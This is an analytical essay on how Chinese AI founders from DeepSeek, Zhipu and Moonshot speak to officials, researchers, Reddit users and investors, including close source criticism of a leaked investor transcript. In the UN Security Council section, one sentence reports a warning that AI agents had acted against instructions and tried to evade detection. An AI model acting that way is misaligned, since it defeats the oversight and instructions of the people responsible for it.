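In February 2025 Ma and Liang both attended a symposium that Xi Jinping held for private entrepreneurs. Neither was on state media's list of the executives who spoke. Liang's remark that the government would not give his company a cent comes from a closed meeting with investors, and it is hard to imagine him saying it at the symposium.

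A company can also choose to adopt the party's language. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) covers charter amendments by Chinese listed companies outside the financial sector from 2015 to 2018. The Communist Party had told state-owned enterprises to write its role into their charters. Private companies had no such duty, yet about 6% of them added similar provisions. Because the great majority did not, a private company's choice to put this language in its charter carries some information. A patriotic phrase in a state newspaper carries much less, because almost any founder would go along with it there.

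The gains to companies are harder to measure. In *Political connections, financing and firm performance* (2008), Hongbin Li and colleagues used a nationwide survey of private firms and found that entrepreneurs who belonged to the party had better-performing firms and obtained loans from state institutions more easily, after allowing for education and other differences. They measured membership, though, which is a stronger tie than vocabulary, and the party may prefer to recruit owners whose businesses are promising. The result makes it plausible that political goodwill is worth money in China, but it doesn't show what a founder earns by praising the school system.

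### Researchers talking to researchers

On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, the company and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang Jie of Zhipu convened it. The speakers included Tang, Yang, Lin Junyang (the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models) and Yao Shunyu (a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent). Cyber Zen Heart, a technology blogger's account, posted a Chinese transcript of about 40 pages. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates roughly half of it. The quotations here come from that translation, so anything that seems to be missing may have been cut.

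Tang raised the gap with the United States in his prepared talk. He said the truth was probably that "our gap might still be widening", because most large American models were closed. Recent open releases, he said, might lead some people to think that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He added that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good.

Tang's reason supports only part of his conclusion. If the best American models are closed, outsiders may underestimate how far ahead they are, but secrecy alone cannot make the lead grow. When the panel reached the same subject, Lin suggested how it could grow. He thought American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's. American labs put a huge amount of it into research for next-generation models, he said, while his own side used most of its capacity just to meet delivery requirements.

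The moderator was Li Guangmi, the investor who had taken part in Yang's Overseas Unicorn interview. He asked the panel how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question" and said one is not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin gave 20% and said even that was very optimistic.

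Yao was more hopeful. He called the probability quite high because Chinese teams copy a discovery quickly and often improve on it, as they had in manufacturing and electric vehicles. But he said China would have to make progress on lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and its companies would need either business customers willing to pay or success in foreign markets. He thought the most important obstacle was a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. Earlier, when Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method if one came in 2027, Yao said it was probably still OpenAI. His optimism was about China's chances after others had made a discovery, so he and Lin disagreed less than "quite high" and "20%" suggest.

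On the panel, Tang again acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, then talked mostly about why it might close. He had hopes for younger researchers who dared to take risks, and he thought the government could help give them more time for real innovation.

Yang was not on the panel, so nobody put the question to him there. ChinaTalk only summarises his talk, which was full of formulas. According to the summary, he said that the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model during training, had doubled the amount K2 learned from each token. He also said that K2 beat OpenAI on leading benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The benchmark claim concerns one model's scores at one moment, so it is compatible with Tang's view that the wider gap was growing. Yang also quoted a conversation with his own chatbot, to the effect that giving up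 on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. This justifies the work by its value to humanity, whereas the China Daily article two months later focused on China.

Expert listeners discourage exaggeration, as expert readers of the long interviews do, and there were experts in the audience at AGI-Next. Tang even told them that after Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it could not build a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt. He then explained how his team had trained the model further on real programming tasks. Engineers respect a story like that, but it would only be embarrassing in a ministerial meeting.

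Frankness had limits here too. Tang was very confident that 2026 would bring a major change in method but said he would not go into much detail, understandably, in front of three competitors. Lin's comment about cold water shows that he felt some pressure to be upbeat even in this room. Admitting to a gap can also support a request for resources. If the Americans are ahead because they have more chips, then Chinese researchers need more chips, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry. Lin's complaint about delivery work might equally have been meant for his employer. The strongest reason to believe the pessimistic remarks is that people from rival companies, with different interests, gave overlapping accounts of the same constraints.

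Tang's January remark about feeling good does not contradict his argument the following July that AI security comes from openness, since the remark concerns how Chinese models compare with American ones and the argument concerns safety. But in July Tang was defending a practice his company relied on against possible government limits, while in January he was freer to be wry about it. The January remark is therefore the better guide to how he rated open models, though the July argument shows more about what he wanted the government to do.

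DeepSeek sent nobody to AGI-Next. The transcript includes a joke that it could not come "for reasons everyone knows", which ChinaTalk takes to mean the company was busy finishing a model.

### Answering strangers on Reddit

On 10 November 2025, a few days after releasing the K2 Thinking model, Moonshot took questions on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Yang answered alongside his co-founders Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. They wrote in English, so readers have the founders' own words rather than a transcript or translation. However, they posted under usernames, and the identification of one account as Yang's comes from the press.

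When users asked about a report that the model had cost $4.6 million to train, the Moonshot team replied that this was not an official figure and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went on research and experiments. A company that only wanted to look efficient could have left the figure unchallenged. The team also said that it used Nvidia H800 chips, that these were not as good as the best chips in the United States, and that it had fewer of them. Asked when the next major model, K3, would arrive, the team joked that it would come before Sam Altman's trillion-dollar data centre was finished.

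Members of a forum like this welcome technical detail and humour, and they quickly challenge inflated claims because they can download the model and try it the same evening. They can do little to test what a company says about matters that users cannot see, such as which chips it used. The H800 was safe to name because Nvidia had designed it for the Chinese market, and a Chinese company could buy it legally until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. A company that had obtained banned chips would have had strong reason not to mention them on an American website.

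A year earlier, Yang had told Chinese reporters that Moonshot had the most chips per person of the large-model start-ups. On Reddit the team presented itself as outnumbered. Both statements can be true, because Yang was comparing Moonshot with Chinese start-ups and the team was comparing it with American laboratories. Yang's statement helped with recruiting, and the team's suited hobbyists abroad, who tend to like an underdog. Someone who had read only one of the two would have a lopsided idea of Moonshot's resources.

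### The Security Council briefing

In September 2026 France, as president of the UN Security Council, called a high-level meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It would have been a very unusual platform for a Chinese founder.

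The day before the meeting, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in briefing the Council. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited Reuters as reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. It also quoted Chinese experts who saw this as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role and of China's commitment to openness and "win-win cooperation".

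By then a different list of speakers was already public. On 22 September a French official had named four speakers, none from a Chinese company, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). They were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models.

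The reports written after the meeting match the French list. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) refers to executives from three companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) both name the same four speakers as the French official. Xinhua is China's state news agency and would be unlikely to overlook a Chinese company addressing the Council. As far as the public record shows, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot briefed the meeting, though either may have had someone in the room. It is not known why the plan changed, or whether it was ever firm.

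The four speakers covered subjects that a DeepSeek representative would have found hard to avoid. Bengio warned that AI agents from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common global standards for testing models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face came closest to the argument Chinese founders usually make. He wanted wider use of open-source tools so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power.

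China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international discussion drift towards global governance. Because the two governments disagreed so openly, diplomats would probably have taken anything Liang or a colleague said as a supplement to Fu's speech. A founder speaking there would have had to satisfy Beijing and reassure foreign customers in the same few minutes, and could have expressed very few views of his own.

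The planned Security Council briefing provides no evidence of what DeepSeek thinks about AI risk, though anyone who relied on reports from before the meeting might believe the company had stated its views there. The Global Times published an interpretation of the companies' presence before the meeting, much as pictures from the January 2025 symposium linked Liang to the government's plans without any statement from him.

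## What founders tell investors, in public and in private

Investors can sue a founder who misleads them, sell their shares or decline to buy any, while officials and forum users can do little. A founder therefore has more reason to be careful with investors, and also more reason to charm them. Zhipu's leaders spoke to investors in public when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Liang spoke to investors at a closed meeting that May, and a transcript became public two months later.

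### Zhipu at its listing

Zhipu's shares opened at HK$120 on 8 January, valuing the company at more than HK$52.8 billion (about $6.8 billion). Tang Jie's letter to staff came out shortly afterwards. According to TechNode (2026), he wrote that the next model, GLM-5, would launch soon. He also announced X-Lab, a division to explore new model architectures and "new cognitive paradigms", and linked it to the company's long-term plan for AGI.

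The statement about GLM-5 was specific enough to check, and it proved true, since a later version, GLM-5.2, was out by June. X-Lab is harder to judge, because a company can create a division before committing people or money to it. The letter's timing also mattered, because new shareholders wanted to know what would come next, and the company could tell them about a model and a research laboratory.

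Zhipu made a firmer commitment about spending. 數碼港 (2026), the Hong Kong technology park known in English as Cyberport, announced that Zhipu had raised HK$4.3 billion and would put 70% of it, about HK$3 billion, into developing large models. Companies listed in Hong Kong must state in their annual reports how they use such money, so shareholders could notice if much of it went elsewhere.

In Hong Kong, investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus can claim compensation from directors, and a director who authorised the statement can be prosecuted. The rules on market misconduct also cover letters and interviews. They apply to anyone who spreads false or misleading information likely to make others trade, if that person knew it was false or was reckless or negligent about it. Zhang Peng therefore took a legal risk if he exaggerated when he told Fang Sanwen of Xueqiu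 that Zhipu's clients included nine of China's ten largest internet companies.

People can also be held liable for lying about their intentions. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 English case, directors told lenders that their money would pay for expansion, but mainly meant to use it to pay off pressing debts. The court held the directors liable, and one judge said that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. But the person suing has to prove what the directors were thinking at the time, and a company hasn't lied if it sincerely changes its mind later.

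The law therefore constrains claims about customers and revenue much more than claims about AGI. Zhang gave Fang no date for AGI and said that Zhipu had its own definition of it. He also told Fang, in the Geopolitechs translation, "When the market needs a certain form, we will become that form." No shareholder could show that he had broken this promise, because it fits almost any business Zhipu might turn into.

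### Why ambition and caution both pay

Someone involved in funding deals told the business magazine Caijing that a large-model company is essentially priced as an option, not from a model of its cash flow, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*. An option is a right that may end up being worth a great deal or very little. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724.3 million yuan, so buyers on the first day were paying more than 60 times a year's sales, mostly for what the company might become.

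An example with invented figures shows what a founder can gain by talking. Suppose investors think a company has a 10% chance of being worth 3 trillion yuan and will otherwise be worth 100 billion. Its expected value in billions of yuan is:

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 390

A founder who persuades investors that the big plan has a 12% chance of success, rather than 10%, raises the company's expected value to 448 billion. One who leaves the chance at 10% but persuades them that the company would be worth 160 billion even if the plan failed raises it to 444 billion. In this example, arguing for the grand ambition adds about as much as arguing for the dependable business, and the founder gains most by doing both.

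Zhang told Fang that the main purpose of research spending was to raise the upper limit of Zhipu's base model, and he cited forecasts of an AI market worth trillions of dollars. He also conceded that Zhipu could not match the big internet platforms' spending on computing, that the technology had not originated with Zhipu, and that he could not predict the distant future. He said China's way of developing AI was to "keep laying eggs along the way", making each stage useful before reaching the final goal.

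Zhang's admissions may be honest, but they also protect the company, since investors who have heard the risks will find it harder to complain later. His modesty is good evidence that he understood Zhipu's position, though someone who cared little about AGI would have had the same reasons to be modest.

### How the leaked transcript surfaced

Liang's remarks to investors became public without his consent, as far as anyone knows. A PDF of the talk spread through WeChat groups around 21 July 2026, and on 23 July the Chinese business site Huxiu posted the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* ("Transcript of Liang Wenfeng's Talk" from a WeChat Group, 2026).

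Huxiu warned at the top that names, numbers and wording might all be wrong. Speech-recognition software had produced the text, and an AI system had tidied it without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not obtained the original recording to check it against, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The file gave 20 May as the date of the meeting.

Later that day National Business Daily published the best confirmation so far. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), 李 and 温 reported that institutions which had invested in DeepSeek had verified that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were credible. The meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. Liang talked for about two and a half hours, then answered questions for about an hour. The full text ran to 34,000 Chinese characters.

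This confirmation is valuable but limited. The newspaper did not name the institutions or specify whether the people it asked had been at the meeting. Even someone who was there could vouch for the general argument two months later, but hardly for every figure in 34,000 characters.

Other evidence supports the gist. Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* reported in June, before the PDF appeared, that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. Tencent's technology news outlet also obtained a record of the meeting and published 118 lightly edited remarks, which 华尔街见闻 carried in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Tencent had invested in DeepSeek, so its journalists may have been well placed to learn whether the text was genuine, though the article does not explain how they got it.

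DeepSeek never confirmed the document, as Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because the company often ignores reporters. But if the document were forged, DeepSeek could easily have said so, and it had a strong reason to while it was raising money.

The English quotations below come from two partial versions. The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, translated selected questions and answers and left out parts it considered sensitive. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes short phrases within a commentary. Everything else is paraphrased from the Chinese texts. There is good evidence that the meeting took place and fairly good evidence for Liang's main arguments, but any particular word or number is much less certain.

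### Who was being asked for money

The meeting took place during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which opened in April and closed in June. The table combines the amounts in TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) with Caijing's longer list of investors. The last row shows the remainder as a single figure because the reports give no separate amounts for the firms in that row.

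| Investor | Billion yuan | Share of a 50 billion yuan round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 40% |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | 10% |
| JD.com, an online retailer | 3 | 6% |
| NetEase, a games company | 3 | 6% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 6% |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 2% |
| Others, including Monolith, Shixiang and Loyal Valley Capital | About 5 | About 10% |

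Li Guangmi of Shixiang and Cao Xi of Monolith have both interviewed Yang, so some of the people who question Chinese founders in public also fund them.

Most of DeepSeek's investors got little power over the company. They invested through a limited partnership that its chief executive manages, according to Sacra, and agreed not to sell for five years. Caijing's *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (2026) adds that only the state AI fund bought its stake directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

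Even so, Liang was in a strong position. Investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan for a round of 50 billion, according to Caijing's sources. Fortune (2026) judged that DeepSeek did not really need outside funds, given Liang's hedge fund. Liang told the meeting that the round had already eased his greatest worry, losing staff, because employees now held valuable share options. The Information gave a different reason for the fundraising, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek. Both could be true, since a laboratory that discovers how far ahead a rival is may also worry about its researchers leaving.

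Huxiu's text begins in the middle of a sentence that mentions Liang's colleagues, so the audience may have included DeepSeek staff as well as investors. If it did, his praise for the team and its ideals was also addressed to the staff.

### AGI before revenue, again

Liang's main message was the one he had given Waves in 2023 and 2024. He said that DeepSeek's aim was AGI, that its consumer and business products were by-products of that work, and that the company would not turn fully to commerce for a very long time. He compared the opportunities of the past two years to sesame seeds and those still to come to a watermelon.

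He gave investors a fuller explanation than he had given journalists. He called it "restraint" (克制). He argued that AI might eventually account for a tenth of human economic output, and that any company that tried to keep all of that for itself would meet too much resistance to survive. He said a company willing to take less had a better chance of reaching AGI, and even a small share would then be enormous. This appeals to idealists, but he was also promising investors a very large return if they waited.

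Liang insisted that this vision was real, but he could have said so whether or not it was true. He also argued that nobody could explain much of what DeepSeek had done without the vision, which at least invites people to judge him by his conduct. His best example was early 2025, when millions of people suddenly started using DeepSeek's chatbot and outsiders could see that the company made little effort to keep them or earn money from them. It may have chosen to hold back, but it might also have lacked the chips to serve many more users.

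According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. This suggests that they were not central to how Liang presented the company. The omission is stronger evidence than it would be in an interview, because he chose his own subjects for two and a half hours. But it doesn't show what he thinks about the dangers, since investors were an unlikely audience for that discussion.

### Profit

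In July 2024 Liang had told Waves that DeepSeek neither sold at a loss nor made excessive profits, and that its price was slightly above cost. At the investor meeting he said DeepSeek set its prices so that the equipment it bought would pay for itself in ten months, which he considered a reasonable profit. He described this as roughly a sixfold return.

The six probably comes from the equipment's lifespan. Liang mentioned writing off a server over three or five years. If a server runs for five years and earns back its price every ten months, it brings in 60 / 10 = 6 times its price. Over three years the multiple would be 3.6. Neither figure accounts for electricity, staff or research costs, so DeepSeek as a whole could still lose money.

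The transcript's figure of six times cost does not sound like "slightly above" cost, but DeepSeek had already published a similar figure. ChinaTalk describes a February 2025 analysis in which the company put R1's income at $562,027 a day and its profit at 545% of cost, which implies income of about 6.5 times the computing cost. DeepSeek had called the calculation theoretical because much of its traffic was free or discounted. Caijing later relayed a report that DeepSeek's gross margin on paid access to its models was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, which implies income of 1 / (1 − 0.829), or about 5.8 times the direct cost. These figures suggest that the transcript has this number about right.

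In private, Liang mainly added his reasoning. He said that demand would hardly change if he doubled the price, so DeepSeek was choosing to pass up revenue. He added that other companies could not make money running DeepSeek's openly released models at the current price, so openness did not hurt its income. The low price therefore helped customers but also hurt competitors. When one listener typed that a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

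On 17 August DeepSeek raised the base prices of both its models, and Caijing reported increases of between 200% and 400% for using V4-Flash at peak hours. Liang had described his pricing policy in May without promising to keep it, and a shortage of computing power may have raised costs or forced the company to discourage use at busy times. But he had also told investors that staff cheered when he cut a model's price by three quarters, and that being affordable was part of the vision. The increase three months later is a reason to treat his restraint on pricing as a preference he will drop under pressure.

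### Rivals and the American lead

Liang had spoken fairly politely about competitors to Waves, but he was blunter with investors. He said Zhipu also released open models but seemed to do so because it felt forced to, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. He thought China had too many companies building foundation models and would end up with three or four. He expected running models to cost Alibaba or Tencent several times what it would cost DeepSeek.

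Tencent was the largest outside investor in the round, so this last remark may have been tactless. It may also have been a good sales pitch, since an investor with an expensive AI operation of its own might have been keener to own part of a cheaper one. Tencent and JD.com would have welcomed Liang's other assurance, that DeepSeek had never wanted to rival any internet company, large or small, and hoped to help them.

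He spoke respectfully of the leading American laboratories and called OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the most efficient. He thought Anthropic's advantage in coding agents was smaller than people believed and would soon disappear, though he gave no date.

In 2024 he had told Waves that the real gap with America was between originality and imitation. He now told investors that computing power explained every difference, including those in talent and model quality. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Those models, he said, used about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text, while Chinese models used tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting any used for research.

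Blaming a lack of chips also supports a request for resources, as it did at AGI-Next, but Liang then weakened the case for giving him more. He said the money would be very hard to spend because DeepSeek could not buy enough chips at a sensible price, and that his purchasing department would be doing superbly to spend 20 billion yuan that year. In 2024 he had likewise told Waves that the problem was American chip bans, not money. The remark is one of the more credible in the transcript because he made it to investors even though it did nothing to help him raise funds.

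### Huawei chips and "noncompliant" chips

Investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, according to ChinaTalk. Liang told them that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. He reportedly added that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

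This is the most sensitive remark in the transcript, and it is easy to read too much into it. It is unclear from ChinaTalk's phrase whose rules the chips failed to comply with. People usually assume American export controls, but China also restricts purchases of foreign chips. It is also unclear how many chips DeepSeek obtained, or whether it bought or rented them. The phrase comes from a machine transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

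Some who repeated the remark left out all of these doubts. *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary stating that Liang had revealed the "illegal acquisition" of American chips and confirmed American allegations. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views, but a hurried reader could easily mistake this one for an official finding.

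Liang's remark is better evidence that he did not expect the public to read his words than that what he said was true. If he had foreseen publication, he would have had good reason to leave it out. People rarely confess to things they have not done, but this apparent confession also helped Liang with the investors in the room. They were worried about whether DeepSeek could get enough computing power, and he was telling them that it had sources its larger rivals could not use.

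### Selling access as a fallback

One investor asked how Liang would balance pure AGI research with the demands of the capital markets. In The Low Down's translation, he replied, "we want it all." He said a few hundred million US dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026, together with DeepSeek's consumer users, would give the company a commercial base, and with more growth it might soon be profitable. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its existing models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company.

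This plan does not contradict what he had told Waves, because DeepSeek would live on sales only if research stopped paying off. He had not offered journalists any such plan. Hearing what the company would do if AGI never came would reassure an investor, but it would not inspire a researcher deciding whether to join. He had the same goal in both settings but chose to share a different part of his thinking with investors.

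Tencent's reporters recalled that Liang had earlier had a principle of no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation. At the meeting he said that DeepSeek had been doing business all along, which was why it had users and revenue. The two descriptions are consistent if the old principle was about priorities, but investors heard the one that made DeepSeek sound more like a normal company.

The revenue figure was a possibility rather than a forecast. Caijing relayed a report that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026. The Information put DeepSeek's July revenue at an annual rate of at least $400 million, so sales were growing quickly and a total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars was possible.

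### "The government won't give me a single cent"

The most quoted line about the state came when Liang was asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He said it did not, because Bell Labs did not have to commercialise its work and DeepSeek did. A company could have a lofty mission, he said, but "in the end we have to survive", and the government "won't give me a single cent".

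The state AI fund invested a reported 1 billion yuan in the same round, although the line on its own suggests that DeepSeek had nothing to do with state money. Liang probably knew of the fund's interest when he said it. On 8 May, twelve days before the date on the transcript, CoinEx's *William Liang personally invests $20 billion to lead the first round* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the fund was expected to be the second-largest investor. CoinEx's page garbles some of the amounts, so it is a weak source for the details, but it shows that the fund's interest was already public.

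The simplest way to reconcile the two is to read Liang as talking about gifts. The fund bought shares and expects a return, so its money is neither a subsidy nor a rescue. ChinaTalk reads the remark as a promise about what would happen if DeepSeek failed, meant to assure investors that the company would manage its finances soundly. The context supports this reading, because Liang had been asked how a research laboratory covers its costs.

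The size of the fund's investment is a poor guide to its importance. It was about 2% of the round, the smallest amount reported for any named investor. But the fund had voting rights and could sell whenever it liked, while companies that had invested three, five or ten times as much had no vote and could not sell freely. Liang's remark is reasonable evidence that he did not count on the government to keep DeepSeek going, but not that the state was absent or lacked influence over the company. On the day Zhipu listed, by contrast, its chairman, Liu Debing, publicly thanked the Hong Kong government for its foresight and strong support.

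### Why a closed meeting is no window on the mind

Liang was less guarded in May than in his published interviews, as his remarks about Zhipu and noncompliant chips show. But the transcript may still not show what he really thinks, because he was talking to people whose money he wanted, or whose money he had just accepted and whose patience he would need for at least five years.

Liang had less need than most founders to tell investors what they wanted to hear, because they were offering more money than he would take. By the second round, investors were pitching to him. A manager at a state-backed fund told Caijing that when he sought a place in that round, his contact asked him to write a paragraph on how his institution could help DeepSeek.

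A founder who can choose his investors has a different reason to shape what he says, which is to find people who will leave him alone. Telling them that commerce comes second and that the rewards are far away drives off the impatient ones before they invest, and gives him an answer if the others complain later. Both a founder who puts AGI first and one who mainly wants to run his company without interference would say this, so a reader can't tell which he is from the statement alone.

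The account of restraint deserves more doubt than the pricing figure or the remarks about scarce chips, because it flattered the speaker and would have pleased anyone listening.

### The pause and the restart

DeepSeek was already negotiating its second round when the transcript spread. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company had told some prospective investors they would not be signing agreements in the coming days, though they had expected to. People familiar with the matter attributed this partly to Liang's frustration at the online reports of what he had told investors in the first round. Bloomberg had not verified the posts, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions.

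If Liang was angry about the posts, that is further evidence that they were close to the truth, although he could also have been angry at being misquoted. The word "partly" leaves room for other causes. An investor close to DeepSeek told Caijing in late July that the company was under considerable pressure over its new model. The finished version of V4 had been due in the middle of the month, but only the smaller V4-Flash had appeared by the 31st. DeepSeek might have preferred to finish its negotiations after the release anyway.

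The round soon resumed. Caijing reported the restart on 4 August, according to *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026). That article says the suspension lasted about a month, but the dates of the other reports imply less than two weeks. Bloomberg also reported the restart and described DeepSeek as "riding high" after the release of V4-Flash, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Funding Round to Raise $8 Billion*. The terms were no worse than those DeepSeek had been seeking in July, so the leak, however much it embarrassed Liang, did not put investors off.

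ChinaTalk wrote that he had also pushed back plans to list on the stock market. If so, the delay was short, because by 27 August Caijing's sources were saying that DeepSeek was hiring banks and speeding up its preparations to list in Shanghai. A Shanghai prospectus would have to disclose audited revenue and costs, which readers could compare with some of the leaked figures.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. ChinaTalk asked which member of the audience had reason to undermine Liang's plan, but the leak may not have been hostile. Feng found that readers on Chinese social media admired the transcript for its modesty and long-term ambition, and a listener who admired the same qualities could have leaked it.

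Caijing's sources said that DeepSeek and its investors wanted to keep the restarted round quiet, and that some institutions from earlier talks had not heard it was under way. Liang now knows that a complete transcript of a closed meeting can end up on WeChat, so if another one leaks, readers will have less reason to assume that he was speaking freely.

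## Errors of transcription and translation

Before Liang's words at the leaked investor meeting reached English readers, speech recognition software transcribed them, AI cleaned up the transcript, editors selected and shortened passages, translators put some of those into English, and somebody wrote a headline. 姚 (2026) reports in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* that the 42-page PDF that spread in July gives its preparation date as 16 July 2026, eight weeks after the meeting. A note in the file refers readers to the original recording in case of error, but 姚 looked for the recording inside and outside China and could not find it. Readers can therefore check a doubtful word only against other Chinese versions and the sense of the passage.

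### One remark on its way into English

Liang told investors how DeepSeek's staff divide their time. The Chinese outlet 别处发生 spent a month collecting his remarks from various people and published 52 of them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). In that version, Liang calls work that comes from above zhengshi (正事), roughly "proper business", and hopes it will take up no more than half of anyone's time. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), 凤凰网科技's digest of the PDF, instead has zhengshi (正式), which means "formal" and is pronounced identically. "Formal" makes no sense as the subject of that sentence, so Liang almost certainly said "proper business".

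The summary at the top of Huxiu's page repairs the sentence by adding a noun, so that "formal cross-team projects" take up no more than half of working time. ChinaTalk's English commentary uses "mandatory" tasks, which is closer to what Liang meant but loses his everyday wording. The difference matters for judging how free DeepSeek's researchers are. Liang was talking about all work assigned from above, while a limit on cross-team projects alone would let managers fill the other half of the week with other assignments.

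### What the software misheard

English names inside Mandarin sentences seem to have been particularly hard to transcribe. In Huxiu's text, Liang describes a price cut on a model called "DDCP", which does not exist. 别处发生 avoids the name by writing "one of our models". *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (机构调研记, 2026) names the model as DeepSeek V4, which is plausible, but doesn't tell readers that this is a guess. In another passage, Liang talks about training a model as big as "AI", which is probably a mistranscription of "OpenAI".

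The most consequential garbled passage may be in an exchange that The Low Down translated. An investor contrasts continual learning, an unsolved research problem, with getting a coding agent to "the MILES/office level", which the investor considers fairly certain. Liang answers that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is still a goal. Momentum Works explains in a note to the translation that MILES and MIS refer to Miles, a DeepSeek framework for training models by reinforcement learning.

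That explanation fits the exchange badly, because a company would not talk about its coding agent catching up with its own training software, and the note doesn't explain "office". Anthropic's models Mythos and Opus fit much better. "Opus" sounds a little like "office", "Mythos" could shrink to "MIS" in a fast Mandarin sentence, and both are obvious targets for a rival's coding agent. The timing also fits, since Mythos was in the news before the meeting. The full title of The Information's 17 April episode, *DeepSeek’s Potential $10B+ Valuation, LinkedIn’s AI Agent Win* (2026), goes on to mention the risks of Mythos. A later episode, *Why Anthropic’s Mythos Forced a $7.4B DeepSeek Fundraise* (2026), links the model directly to the funding round for which Liang was speaking.

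On this reading, Liang forecast that DeepSeek would catch up with Opus and was unsure about Mythos. The reading remains a reconstruction, because nobody who attended the meeting has publicly confirmed it. Liang also did not specify which version of Opus he meant, so the forecast would be hard to check even if the names were certain.

An extra "not" (不) reverses the meaning of another line. In Huxiu's text, Liang calls restraint a strategy of giving up some things to gain others. He then says that "not open-sourcing" (不开源) works the same way and is a kind of rangli (让利), a concession that lets others share the profit. The 别处发生 version has "open-sourcing is a concession". Liang goes on to say that the concession makes employees proud, holds the company together and pleases other people in the industry. Only open-sourcing would do all that, so the "not" is almost certainly an error.

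Tencent's edited version, which 华尔街见闻 carried, also has "not open-sourcing". The Tencent and Huxiu texts share a muddled phrase in which Liang rejects running the company by "what KPI I want to achieve, no appraisal". Two transcribers working separately would be unlikely to produce the same muddle, so both texts probably come from one machine transcript and should count as one source for the "not", against one version without it.

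### What editors changed

Editors remove some of these errors and make changes of their own. 李 and 温 published their first version in National Business Daily at 4:59 p.m. on 23 July. A second version, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), followed at 7:47 p.m. In between, the newspaper corrected a wrong character in "the more restrained you are, the likelier you are to get this done", dropped Liang's remark that Zhipu's openness felt forced, and softened "different from ours" to "not entirely the same as ours". Someone who read only the second version would think Liang was more polite about Zhipu than he was.

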